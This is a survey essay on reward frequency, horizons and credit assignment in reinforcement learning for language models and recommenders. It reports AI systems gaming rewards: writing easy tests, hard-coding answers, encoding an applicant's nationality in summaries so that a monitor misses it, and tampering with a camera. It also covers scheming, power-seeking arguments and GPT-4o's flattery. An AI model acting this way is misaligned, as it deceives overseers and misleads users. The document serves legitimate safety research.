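The first figure in each table cell is the share of travel plans that passed every check. The second is the average score on seven sets of factual questions, which the agent answered with a Wikipedia search tool it hadn't used in training.

| Reward | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
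|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 6.9 / 11.5 | 12.2 / 30.7 | 19.7 / 41.9 |
| Dense | 33.1 / 24.3 | 47.0 / 31.6 | 62.8 / 36.7 |
| Semi-sparse | 30.1 / 25.6 | 48.2 / 34.2 | 58.9 / 42.9 |
| Sparse | 33.8 / 21.8 | 46.6 / 31.6 | 60.9 / 38.7 |
| Staged | 34.9 / 16.9 | 49.9 / 35.0 | 57.0 / 41.1 |

On travel plans, the largest model did best with the dense reward, but only by 19 plans in 1,000 over the sparse reward. On the unfamiliar questions, the dense reward gave it the lowest score of the four, 5.2 points below its score before reinforcement learning.

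The paper concludes that overly dense rewards make a model fit the training task too closely and lose more general skills. The other columns offer little support for this conclusion. The sparse reward also lowered the largest model's score on unfamiliar questions, by 3.2 points. The smallest model scored higher on those questions with the dense reward than with the sparse one, and the middle model scored the same with both. Even if the conclusion is right, a model that loses skill at factual questions hasn't necessarily become short-sighted.

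### The same progress, paid once or in parts

A direct test of frequency would pay out the same score in one sum or in instalments. Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, come close. For each problem, they take one reference solution and list the intermediate results it passes through. A model's progress, φ, is the number of these results it has reached. In one version, the model receives its final φ as a single score for the whole attempt. In the other, they cut the attempt into segments and reward each one with

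φ at the end of the segment − φ at its start

Without discounting, these rewards add up to the final φ, so an attempt earns the same total in both versions.

A model might solve the problem by a shorter route that skips some of the listed results. To avoid penalizing this, Fu and colleagues count a result as reached once the model has reached everything that depends on it, so a correct answer earns full credit by any route. They prove that if some policy always reaches the answer, the best policies are the same as with a reward for correct answers alone. They need that condition because failed attempts keep their partial credit, which potential-based shaping would remove at the end.

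They tested this on GSM-Infinite, a set of computer-generated word problems of adjustable length. A separate language model judged how many intermediate results each attempt reached. The table shows success rates for a model with 1.7 billion parameters after 400 million training tokens.

| Reward | Length 8 | Length 16 | Length 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.4% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Right answer only | 68.4% | 8.4% | 9.1% |
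| Progress, paid once | 75.8% | 33.4% | 8.9% |
| Progress, paid in four parts | 65.2% | 41.5% | 19.1% |
| Logical soundness of each segment | 32.9% | 7.5% | 8.0% |

Rewarding progress in four parts worked worse than giving a single reward on the shortest problems but better on the longer ones, and it more than doubled the success rate at length 24. If frequent rewards made the model neglect distant results, they should have hurt performance most on the longest problems.

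The last row shows that results depend heavily on what the reward measures. This reward also scored each segment, but for logical soundness rather than progress toward the answer, and at every length it did worse than rewarding only correct answers. A sound segment may bring the model no closer to the answer, like the empty steps that earned points in Gao's experiment.

Fu and colleagues attribute the advantage of frequent rewards to less noisy updates. Suppose a task has n parts and the model gets each right with probability p. In their analysis, the signal-to-noise ratio of the updates shrinks like p^(n/2) when only full success earns a reward, and like 1/√n when the model receives a single reward for its total progress. With p = 0.8, going from 8 parts to 24 divides the first ratio by about 6 and the second by only 1.7. Rewarding progress at each turn can do better still, because the credit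 for one part no longer depends on luck in the others. That luck can hide the value of a part, just as the apples hid the value of the key.

In tasks with natural turns, such as a series of separate arithmetic puzzles, rewards at each turn also beat a single reward for full success, and the margin grew with the number of turns. On real competition mathematics, a model rewarded for progress scored higher than one trained on right answers alone in one contest set, HMMT25 (37.9% against 35.4%), but lower in another, AIME25 (53.5% against 56.0%).

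Another experiment did produce something that looks like impatience. Fu and colleagues trained models on very hard problems with a limit of either 4,000 or 8,000 tokens per answer, then tested both with a limit of 16,000. The model trained with the 8,000-token limit did worse. It tended to guess an answer and stop early, even though its limit was now twice as high.

Fu and colleagues suspect that pressure to finish within the training limit caused this, but they haven't tested that explanation. The model trained with 8,000 tokens could occasionally solve a problem, so rushing to an answer sometimes earned a reward. The model trained with 4,000 had no chance of finishing and earned rewards only for intermediate results, yet it was less hasty and kept working when it had more tokens. Both received the same kind of reward, so reward frequency can't explain the difference.

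### Dividing long tasks into shorter ones

With rewards for progress, training has to trace each outcome back through fewer steps to find its causes. Developers of language-model agents reward milestones, such as finding the right object before using it. *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026) first measured the problem without such rewards in ALFWorld, a set of household tasks carried out in text. A small model trained with GRPO on final success completed 76.7% of tasks needing at most four steps, but only 53.5% of those needing more than seven. Between 39% and 47% of training attempts made some progress but received a reward of 0, the same as complete failures.

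Its method, BEACON, splits each attempt into segments at the milestones, shapes the rewards within each segment, and evaluates actions both within their segment and across the whole attempt. A good early action then keeps some credit even if a mistake follows the next milestone. On three sets of tasks, BEACON improved on GRPO by 26.2% to 73.6% in relative terms, with larger gains on longer tasks.

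*A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports a larger improvement for an agent that navigates websites. Training with milestone rewards raised the success rate of a 12-billion-parameter model from 6.4% to 43.0%. Those figures compare the model before and after training, so they don't show how much a final reward alone would have raised the success rate.

Giving only a final reward doesn't guarantee patient behaviour. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment in language models, describes an "echo trap" in which agents rewarded once per attempt settled into safe, repetitive actions. Repetition earned these agents no extra points, unlike in Gao's experiment. The survey attributes the behaviour to the single final score, which doesn't show which choices mattered.

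A developer can also improve credit assignment without adding any step rewards. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, keep the single final reward and ask which actions look important in hindsight:

1. After a successful attempt, they add its outcome to the model's prompt.
2. They calculate how probable the model finds each of its earlier actions, now that it has this information.
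3. They divide that figure by the average for the whole attempt. Actions with a ratio above 1 get more credit, and actions below 1 get less, within set limits.
4. They combine this with the ordinary GRPO score, so that the final result still guides the whole attempt. In successful attempts, they ignore any negative correction.

With a 7-billion-parameter model, this raised the success rate from GRPO's 77.6% to 91.4% in ALFWorld, and from 66.1% to 73.8% in WebShop, a simulated online shop. Spreading credit to neighbouring actions raised the ALFWorld rate to 96.9%. The reward still arrived just as late, which suggests that much of the trouble with these long tasks came from failed credit assignment rather than a preference for early rewards.

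## Training that ignores later rewards on purpose

Hindsight credit assignment and transported value both help credit early actions for the later rewards they led to. Researchers at Google DeepMind built a method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), that blocks this on purpose. It is meant to stop agents from learning multi-step plans that earn a high reward but that the designers would reject if they understood them.

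*MONA* calls this multi-step reward hacking if at least two of the steps are needed together. For example, an agent might use an early step to influence how its later work is scored. Developers usually deal with reward hacking by noticing the bad behaviour and changing the reward, which fails if nobody can tell that the behaviour is bad.

### How MONA assigns credit

Training works as follows:

1. The agent carries out the task, which may take many steps.
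2. An overseer (a person, another model or a fixed formula) scores each action. The score includes a forecast of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task, which the researchers call approval. The overseer makes this forecast without checking what the action actually led to.
3. The training program cuts the run into single steps and reinforces each action according to its own score alone.

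If r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at later steps, the two kinds of training favour the action a in state s that maximises

ordinary training: r(s, a) + expected value of (γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …)

MONA: r(s, a) + approval(s, a)

In ordinary training, an agent learns by trial and error which actions lead to later rewards, but under MONA it learns about the future only from the overseer's forecast. TAMER, which trained agents on people's key presses, also used γ = 0, but its inventors wanted faster learning, while the MONA researchers want to restrict which plans an agent can learn.

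If approval equals the discounted value of the next state under the best policy, ignoring later rewards doesn't make the agent perform worse. The same is true of potential-based shaping when V* is the potential. If approval instead reflects how well a human expert would do from the next state, the agent does at least as well as the expert by the task's own reward. It can do better because it picks the best action at each step given what the expert would do next.

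*MONA* also proves that an ordinary agent can raise its training objective by influencing any later state or reward, while a MONA agent can do so only by influencing the immediate result of its action and the score for that action. A MONA agent therefore still has a reason to make an action look better to the overseer than it is, but no reason to use that action to set up a higher score later.

### Three tests

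The researchers compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings, giving both the same rewards at the same steps. The first two settings used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, on two-step tasks.

In the coding task, the model first writes tests for a programming problem and then writes a program that should pass them. A second language model scores the tests for correctness but not for thoroughness. The program's score is the share of those tests it passes, and this score counts ten times as much as the score for the tests.

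The table shows why this can go wrong. The pass rates are invented, and the totals leave out small rewards and penalties for format and length.

| Tests the model writes | Score for the tests | Score for the program | Credit for writing the tests, ordinary | Credit for writing the tests, MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Correct but too easy | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

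With ordinary training, the model learned to write easy tests and poor programs that passed them. It earned more measured reward than the MONA model but did worse on high-quality tests that it never saw in training. The pattern held over ten training runs for each method. The MONA model also tried the easy-test strategy, but its training didn't reinforce it.

As the table shows, MONA gives the model equal incentive to write easy tests and thorough ones. If easy tests are also easier to get right, the first score slightly favours them. The MONA model's better tests presumably come partly from tendencies the language model already had.

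In the second task, the model summarises a loan application and then decides from the summary alone whether to accept it. The researchers invented the applications so that the applicant's nationality always predicted the right decision, while comparing income with expenses predicted it 70% of the time. They wanted the model to ignore nationality, and a monitor penalised summaries that mentioned or hinted at it. A right decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so the best possible average without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

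The MONA model scored roughly 0.4. The ordinary model scored close to 1, so it must have been using nationality. Yet the monitor gave both models average penalties below 0.002 out of 1. When the researchers changed only the nationality on each application, the ordinary model's score fell sharply and the MONA model's didn't. The ordinary model had learned to pass nationality through the summary without mentioning it.

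The researchers tested whether this plan needed both steps by giving the ordinary model's summaries to an untrained copy of Gemini. Early in training, the copy made decisions nearly as well as the ordinary model, so the summary alone was nearly enough for good decisions. Later in training, the ordinary model made better decisions than the copy, which suggests that it had learned to write summaries that only it could fully use.

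The monitor had little effect. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of its penalty, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. The ordinary model still used nationality without mentioning it. The researchers think Gemini already tended to avoid the subject before this training. The penalties were so close to zero that MONA gave the model very little to learn from at the first step, so the summaries mostly stayed the same.

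The third setting, Camera Dropbox, has longer runs of up to 50 steps. An agent on a 4-by-4 grid earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 points per step. The designers want it to push in one box. A camera normally ends the run after the first box, but the agent can interfere with the camera and score twice. For approval, the researchers used the value function of a policy that always pushes in exactly one box.

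*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), an independent preprint, gives final figures for this task. Heath took them from data that the DeepMind researchers released and didn't repeat the training. With ordinary training, agents interfered with the camera and scored twice in 91.5% of runs and did what the designers wanted in 7.7%. With MONA, the figures were 0% and 99.9%.

| Measure | Ordinary training | MONA |
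|---|---|---|
| Coding, score on the model's own tests | Higher | Lower |
| Coding, score on separate tests | Lower | Higher |
| Loans, average reward | Close to 1 | About 0.4 |
| Camera, undesired behaviour | 91.5% | 0% |
| Camera, intended behaviour | 7.7% | 99.9% |

To test whether MONA does more than keep agents from discovering the undesired plan, the researchers started MONA training from a policy that always interfered with the camera. The agent unlearned this habit and took about as many training steps to reach the intended behaviour as an agent that started from scratch.

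These experiments separate how often rewards arrive from whether credit passes between steps, two things people often confuse. Under ordinary training, which scored every step, agents still learned the multi-step plans, so frequent rewards don't remove such plans. Blocking credit from passing between steps did remove them, even though rewards were just as frequent.

But ordinary training doesn't always produce such plans. In a fourth setting, two language models bid against each other in a series of auctions. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The models tried various ways of coordinating but settled on bidding up to their limits, just as they did under MONA. The researchers suspect a problem with the learning setup and treat the result as inconclusive.

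### What MONA gives up

An agent trained with MONA will almost always earn less measured reward than one that optimises the whole run. In the loan task it earned about 0.6 points less per application. The designers welcomed this loss because the other agent earned the extra points through behaviour they didn't want.

If the reward is accurate, ignoring later rewards does make the agent perform worse. *MONA* gives the example of AlphaGo, a program whose 37th move in a game against the Go champion Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to experts but later proved brilliant. An overseer scoring that move in advance would probably have rated it low. The researchers therefore didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, but proposed it for future systems whose plans people can't evaluate.

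A designer can compromise by letting credit pass back over a few steps and using approval for everything after that. In Camera Dropbox, longer horizons made agents better at the task but also more likely to interfere with the camera. When the researchers changed the task so that blocking the camera took more boxes, the horizon could be longer before agents began to interfere. To choose a safe horizon, a designer would have to know how long the shortest harmful plan is. In Denis's corridor, the designer instead has to make γ high enough.

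Looking further ahead doesn't always earn an agent more reward. *MONA* describes a small task in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91, while one that looks two steps ahead earns −91. The one-step agent takes the better route because that route's first reward happens to be higher.

MONA also doesn't prevent an agent from earning a high score for bad work within a single action. In the coding task, the model sometimes wrote a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. A penalty for long programs, rather than MONA itself, made this a poor strategy. Designers therefore have to choose steps small enough to judge, because a step that is too large can hide a whole plan.

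### When approval depends on results

An overseer who doesn't trust a forecast might prefer to wait for the actual outcome. In one version of the loan task, the researchers let a frozen copy of the model make the decision and used the outcome as the approval for the summary. Training was still short-sighted, because each action received credit only for its own score. But the model learned to write summaries that steered the frozen copy's decisions, which came to depend on nationality.

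*MONA* places ways of producing approval on a scale by how much they depend on results. At the safest end, the overseer predicts how an action would help if the overseer had to finish the task. At the other end, the overseer waits for the real outcome and computes the same long-run return as ordinary training, so the two methods are equivalent.

Forecasts from a more powerful predictor lie in between. If an overseer asked traders in a prediction market how the loan decision would turn out, the traders might notice the hidden clue and correctly forecast a high reward. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it worked.

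Few follow-up experiments seem to have appeared since. Heath replaced the ideal approval in Camera Dropbox with one learned by two simple classifiers. One predicts whether an action belongs to the intended behaviour, the other predicts whether it belongs to the undesired behaviour, and the approval is the difference between their outputs. In the best calibrated run, the agent did not interfere with the camera, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time.

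That run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most of Heath's results come from a single run per setting. Heath acknowledges that an agent that can barely push a box into the hole has little chance to interfere with the camera. The second classifier also has to learn what the undesired behaviour looks like, whereas MONA is meant for cases where the overseer can't recognise it.

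In the comments on the *MONA* blog post, a reader worried that an agent trained to use a computer would learn actions that look good to its overseer but achieve nothing. Someone replied with the example of booking a restaurant table. If the overseer wrongly approves a click on the menu, it should approve going back at the next step, so the agent would waste some clicks but still get the table. They also suggested letting the overseer see the immediate result of each click, which would prevent many such mistakes. Nobody in the discussion reports having tried this.

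### Short-sighted training and short-sighted reasoning

MONA restricts which actions training reinforces. In 2020, the safety researcher Richard Ngo raised the separate question of whether the trained model also reasons only about the near future.

If the overseer's approval for each action matches that action's long-run value, the model has to pick actions that work out well in the long run to earn high approval. A capable model may do this by reasoning about the long run, so it may look as far ahead as the overseer does, even though training optimizes only the immediate approval for each action.

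Ngo supported this by showing that perfect approval and perfect reward carry the same information. If M(s, a) is the approval for an action, a designer can turn it into a reward for ordinary training with

reward = M(s, a) − γ · (highest M available in the next state)

In the three-step corridor, only reaching the goal is rewarded. With γ = 0.9, the ideal approvals for the three steps forward are 0.81, 0.9 and 1. The formula turns them into rewards of 0, 0 and 1, which is the corridor's original sparse reward. An agent trained with γ = 0 and approval at every step therefore learns the same route as one trained with γ = 0.9 and a reward only at the goal, so an observer couldn't tell from the route which agent was trained to ignore later rewards.

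Rohin Shah, later the senior author of *MONA*, agreed that short-sighted training needn't produce short-sighted reasoning, but he defended such training for a different reason. A small error in an ordinary reward can make a disastrous plan the best one, because a long-horizon agent may gain from seizing resources or power whatever the reward is for. A small error in approval is much less likely to do this, since the overseer would have to approve the plan's steps. In the boat-racing game, a person judging each turn of the wheel wouldn't have approved of driving in circles.

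Ngo answered with the example of an agent that collects berries. If an overseer approves whatever seems likely to bring in more berries, the agent again has a reason to gather resources and power, because these help it collect berries. Shah replied that the overseer would disapprove if they saw the agent trying to take over the world. Ngo answered that an attentive overseer could also penalize this through an ordinary reward.

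They also disagreed about the drawbacks. When an agent sends an email, an ordinary trainer can give it a reward of 0 and wait for the reply to show whether the email was any good. A short-sighted trainer has to judge the email straight away. The trainer could instead wait and score every action based on the result, but if the agent had manipulated the trainer along the way, the trainer would then approve each manipulative step. The frozen copy in the loan task later produced a similar failure.

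Much of the dispute is about how people judge actions. Ngo thinks that for difficult tasks, people can judge an action only by predicting its consequences and rating those, so they might as well wait and see what the consequences are. Shah thinks people often judge by habits and rules. He also expects overseers to be more capable than the agents they train, for example because other AI systems help them. For an agent more capable than its overseer, he doesn't expect short-sighted training to be much better than ordinary training at producing the right behaviour in new situations.

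The DeepMind experiments support Shah's claim only in small tasks where the flaw in the reward takes two or more steps to exploit and each step's score is harmless by itself. In Camera Dropbox, random errors in the approval made the intended behaviour less reliable, and an agent with very noisy approval was worse at avoiding interference than one with no approval. However, random errors differ from a consistent mistake in an overseer's judgement, and a 4-by-4 grid is too simple for disastrous outcomes to occur.

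*MONA* accepts Ngo's main point. A language model trained only to predict the next word can still write a coherent paragraph, because it imitates text by people who planned ahead. Such a model may keep its planning habits through any amount of short-sighted training. *MONA* also considers a model that works out its own situation and acts now to commit itself to a later course of action. Training with MONA wouldn't reward this, but it wouldn't necessarily prevent it.

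### Hidden incentives from an outer loop

Even an agent too simple to reason can act for later rewards under short-sighted training. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) demonstrated this with a game in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. At each step, the agent either cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on both that move and its previous one.

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
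|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the agent's reward by half a point now and raises it by a full point at the next step. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per step, compared with −0.5 for one that always defects. An agent that maximises its discounted return should cooperate when the discount factor γ is above 0.5 and defect when it is below. Few of the experiments on reward frequency offer such a direct choice between a small gain now and a larger one later.

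Krueger and colleagues used γ = 0 to train very small agents, each with a policy that was a single number. On their own, these agents learned to defect, as agents trained with γ = 0 should.

The researchers then added population-based training, a common way of tuning a learning algorithm. It trains several agents side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth, then slightly changes each agent's settings, such as its learning rate. Each agent still learned with γ = 0, but with large populations and short intervals, the agents often cooperated most of the time.

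An agent that happens to have been cooperating benefits from its earlier moves, so it scores well when the outer loop compares the agents. The loop copies it, and cooperation spreads. The selection process therefore takes later rewards into account, even though each agent's learning rule ignores them.

Krueger and colleagues proposed two ways this happens and tested each separately. First, they replaced the population with an outer loop that adjusted an agent's policy to maximise its total reward over several steps. Agents cooperated only when the total covered more than one step, so a longer horizon in the outer loop was enough to produce far-sighted behaviour.

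The other way needs no outer loop. In three of five runs, agents trained by Q-learning with γ = 0 and a 10% chance of taking a random action kept cooperating about 80 to 90% of the time. An agent that usually repeats its last action mostly cooperates after cooperating, for a reward of 0, and defects after defecting, for a reward of −0.5. It can then make a credit-assignment error that makes it look patient, crediting the current action with a reward that came from the previous one.

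So a designer who sets γ to 0 may still get an agent that acts for later reward. A developer who trained several agents with MONA and kept the one with the highest total reward would also select for long-run results, though much more weakly than an automated loop that selects thousands of times.

To fix this, the researchers moved each agent to a different copy of the game at every step. The benefit of cooperating then goes to whichever agent arrives next, so an agent that cooperates no longer scores better than the others in the outer loop. Cooperation fell to nearly the level of agents trained alone, except with small populations and very short intervals, where it reached up to 20%.

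The remedy didn't work well in their more realistic test, a simulated news service in which recommendations change what readers like and who keeps using it. Each recommender learned only to predict the next click. With population-based training, the recommenders predicted clicks more accurately but also changed readers' interests faster and further. This extra change appeared only among recommenders with an accuracy above 60%. The simulation made readers' interests shift by design, so it can't show how large the effect would be among real readers.

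### Goals that reach beyond training

Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* is about scheming, in which an AI system behaves well during training in order to gain power later. He distinguishes the period over which training rewards a model, which he calls the episode, from the period that the model's own goals cover, which can be different. If a robot vacuum cleaner receives its reward at the end of each day, it might come to aim at a clean floor today or at a clean floor for years. Both goals could lead it to clean in the same way during training and so earn the same reward.

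Carlsmith thinks goals reaching beyond the episode become more likely if developers train models to pursue long-term goals. Developers can do this with long episodes, or with short episodes that reward the model for serving some long-term purpose. MONA has the shortest possible episode, a single step, but its overseer bases approval on how useful an action will be later. By Carlsmith's reasoning, an accurate and far-sighted overseer might therefore encourage the long-term goals that the short horizon is meant to prevent.

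The same distinction weakens the idea that dense rewards produce short-sighted goals, because even a short episode doesn't determine how far into the future the model's own goals extend.

There is almost no direct evidence on this last sense of "short-horizon". The DeepMind researchers tested their agents on the tasks they had trained on, or on new problems of the same kind. Krueger and colleagues observed their agents during training. Neither team took an agent that had finished training and had it choose between a small early payoff and a larger later one in an unfamiliar task. Even that test would be hard to interpret with a language model, which may have learned to plan from human text before reinforcement learning began. An experimenter would need to compare the model's choices with those it made before reinforcement learning, and with those of a copy trained on the same tasks with later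 rewards credited to earlier steps.

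## Deployed products trained on immediate user feedback

A recommender system chooses which videos, songs or posts to show each user. It usually learns from immediate responses, such as clicks, views and likes, although the company that runs it wants users to keep coming back for months. Chat assistants learn partly from ratings of single replies, but a reply may prove useful or harmful only later.

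Products trained on immediate user feedback can do badly in the long run for reasons other than frequent rewards, so their failures don't by themselves show that frequent rewards make a system short-sighted. The designers may have trained the system to maximise only the user's next response, which gives it a horizon of one step however often rewards arrive. That response may also be a poor measure of what the designers want, as when people click on a misleading headline and regret it.

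### Why clicks are frequent and returns are rare

A recommender system receives click data within seconds, but finding out whether someone becomes a regular visitor takes months. *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems* (Wang, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) reports that, of 2 million occasional visitors to a large platform where Google tests its methods, only 2.3% had become frequent visitors after five months. Among those who became frequent visitors over a ten-month period, the change took about 15 weeks on average.

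Each recommendation also has only a tiny effect on whether a user returns. Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2023), in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, compare this to measuring how one unhealthy meal affects lifelong health. Everything else the user does in those months adds noise, as the apples did in the key-and-door tasks. A recommender with a long enough horizon could therefore still fail at credit assignment, which is one reason companies train on clicks.

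### Spotify: counting one day or sixty

Maystre and colleagues describe a system that recommends podcasts on Spotify, the audio streaming service. The existing system recommended the show that a person was most likely to try. The new one ranked shows by

score = chance of a first listen × (1 + expected number of later days with a listen)

It counted later days, without discounting, until 60 days after the recommendation. The researchers estimated this number separately for each show and each listener's tastes, using data from people who had discovered the show anywhere on Spotify.

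Suppose a listener has a 10% chance of trying a celebrity interview show and would return to it on 2 later days, but has a 6% chance of trying a history show and would return to it on 9 later days. The existing system recommends the interview show. The new system scores the interview show 0.3 and the history show 0.6, so it recommends the history show.

In the first live test, each person received one recommendation from a short list of Spotify's own shows, and the researchers tracked listening for 60 days. For 37% of people, every version tested picked the same show. Among the rest, the new system increased minutes spent on the recommended show by 81% and days with a listen by 32%, compared with the existing system. Fewer people tried the recommended show, so the new system produced fewer immediate listens but more listening later.

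The 81% applies only to the recommended show, and extra time on one show could have replaced time on another. A second, nine-week test checked for this by reordering a whole row of recommendations on the home screen. In the eighth week, total podcast listening was 1.7% higher. Listening to newly discovered podcasts rose by 6.2% over the first six weeks, and 5.4% more people found a show they kept listening to. The benefit took weeks to build, so a short test would have underestimated it.

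This is unusually clear evidence about horizons because both systems used the same estimate of whether someone would try a show, and both counted listens. If the new system ignored all later days (γ = 0), its score would reduce to the existing system's score. The existing system was therefore short-sighted because of its one-day objective, and the researchers fixed this by counting listens over a longer period.

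They also had to solve the credit-assignment problem. They calculated that estimating the effect of a recommendation from all podcast listening over 60 days would have required up to 120,000 times as much data. Counting only listening to the recommended show removed most of the noise, but required assuming that a recommendation doesn't affect listening to other shows.

### Kuaishou: training on the time until people return

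Cai, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*, went further and trained an agent directly on people's return to Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app. Each time a person requests more videos, existing models predict how long the person will watch each one, whether they will like it, and so on. The agent sets the weight of each prediction, and the app shows the six videos with the highest combined scores.

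The main training signal is the time between sessions, which the agent tries to keep short. This signal arrives only once per session. With an ordinary discount factor of γ = 0.9 per request, it would keep only about 5% of its weight at the first of 30 requests. Cai and colleagues therefore discount only between sessions. Their live system used γ = 0.95, which gives a horizon of about 20 sessions.

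They first compared several methods in a simulator built from records of real use.

| Method | Average days until return | People returning the next day |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter search | 2.036 | 58.7% |
| TD3 | 2.009 | 59.2% |
| Time until return only, γ = 0 | 2.001 | 59.6% |
| Time until return only, γ = 0.9 | 1.961 | 60.1% |
| Full method | 1.892 | 61.8% |

The two versions trained only on the time until return differ just in the discount factor, γ. Optimizing for later returns as well as the next one shortened the average gap between returns by 2%, although Cai and colleagues don't report how much results varied between runs.

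The full method, which added frequent rewards back in, brought a larger improvement. The agent also learns from a second critic, which estimates future watch time, likes and other immediate responses, plus a bonus for unfamiliar situations. Cai and colleagues added this critic because learning from the rare signal alone was inefficient, and because users who give more immediate responses tend to return sooner. They also made several other changes, including separate policies for very active and less active people and steps to reduce noise, so the improvement can't be attributed to the frequent rewards alone.

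The live test compared the full method with the parameter search. After about 100 days, people using the full method opened the app 0.45% more often, daily users were up 0.2%, and next-day retention was up 0.053%. These gains are small, but Cai and colleagues say that 0.1% for daily users and 0.01% for retention are statistically significant on such platforms. The test didn't include the same algorithm trained on immediate responses alone, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from training on returns.

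### Google: a better immediate reward

Wang and colleagues kept the immediate reward in a recommender that already used reinforcement learning, but changed what it measured. They first looked for early behaviour that predicted which occasional visitors would become frequent ones, and chose two signs: watching or reading about a wider mix of topics, and returning sooner to the home page.

For variety, they multiplied the reward for each item by

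exp(5 × change in topic variety)

The measure of variety was the entropy of a person's topics over two weeks, which is higher when attention is divided more evenly among more topics. An item's reward is multiplied by 1.65 if it raises entropy by 0.1, and by 0.61 if it lowers entropy by 0.1. In a separate experiment, an item earned 11 times its usual reward when the person soon returned to the home page and went on to something they watched or read properly.

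In live tests, the variety reward raised a measure of overall enjoyment and a proxy for long-term visits, and the gains grew during the experiment. The home-page reward also made people visit more often, mainly those who had rarely visited before. The paper shows the sizes of these effects only in charts.

The improved rewards were still attached to single items, and the system could receive them about as often as before. If frequency had been the main problem, this change should have had little effect, so the results fit better with the view that the old reward left out something that mattered later. The new method also risks rewarding home-page visits for their own sake, since a system could learn to send people back to the home page without giving them a reason to value the visit. In this case, though, satisfied use rose along with home-page visits.

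*Impatient Bandits* (2025) also tries to learn from early responses while treating them as imperfect indicators of a long-term result. Some earlier methods assumed that early responses could fully replace that result.

### How often early and late results disagree

Industry specialists say that product tests rarely reverse direction when they run for longer, which suggests that immediate responses are not usually a bad guide to the long run. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 participants from 15 online platforms and 4 universities. Most participants weren't much worried about reversals and thought that the published literature exaggerates them because a reversal makes a more interesting story. In 200 tests at Netflix, launch decisions made after two weeks would have matched those made after two months 95% of the time.

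The exceptions that they list mostly involve the quality of content, aggressive attempts to make money from players of games, and prices.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Time spent fell | Time spent was higher after a year |
| Facebook removed some quality checks from its ranking | Impressions were up about 0.4% after a month | Activity was lower after two years |
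| YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower | Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time was higher after three months |
| Bing made its search results less relevant | People put more effort into refining searches | People came back less often |

In these cases, a system that maximised early activity could have made the worse choice, accepting a larger loss later for a small gain now. But the companies changed the content or the ranking, not how often a learning algorithm received rewards, so the cases show the danger of judging too early but not whether frequent rewards make agents short-horizon.

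The Netflix figure is also weaker support for training on clicks than it may seem. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023), which analysed these tests, focuses on predicting an outcome from earlier values of the same outcome. Two weeks of a long-term measure can predict two months of it well even if clicks do not. A product test also compares only a few versions, while training searches a vast number of possible behaviours and can find the rare ones that earn clicks but drive people away.

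Even retention can be the wrong measure, because people may return every day to an app they wish they used less. A recommender with a very long horizon could make this worse if its reward counts only visits. *Better Feeds* (Knight-Georgetown Institute, 2025) suggests asking people whether they regret their time on a platform or feel they have lost control of it.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI began changing the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring the earlier version in full the next day.

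OpenAI wrote in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. Read alone, this sounds like an admission that immediate rewards had made the model short-sighted.

A fuller account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes a problem with what the rewards measured. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. User feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, so it probably made the shift towards flattery worse. The company called this an early assessment and also listed changes to memory and to the freshness of the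 training data as possible causes.

By this account, the model's response to a prompt was rated during training, and highly rated responses became more likely. A flattering reply can earn a high rating because the person likes it at once, even though the model receives no series of small rewards. Thumbs-up data may also be quite sparse, since pressing the button is optional. Giving the same rating less often would still favour flattery.

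OpenAI also relied on early signals when it decided to release the update. Automated evaluations generally looked good, and a small trial suggested that people liked the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because of the positive signals from users. A longer trial or a specific test for flattery might have caught the problem. However, neither account describes an experiment that changed only the timing of feedback.

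### Rating advice before or after its consequences

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled version of this problem. In their main task, a chatbot helps a shopper choose among three products. The shopper might need, for example, a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot can see all the products' features, but the shopper has to ask about them. The shopper then buys one of the products or leaves without buying.

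The researchers trained the chatbot in two ways, using another language model to play the shopper and the rater:

1. In the ordinary version, the rater compares conversations as soon as the shopper has made a choice.
2. In the hindsight version, the rater first learns how the choice turned out, such as whether the television really has 8K resolution, and then compares the conversations.

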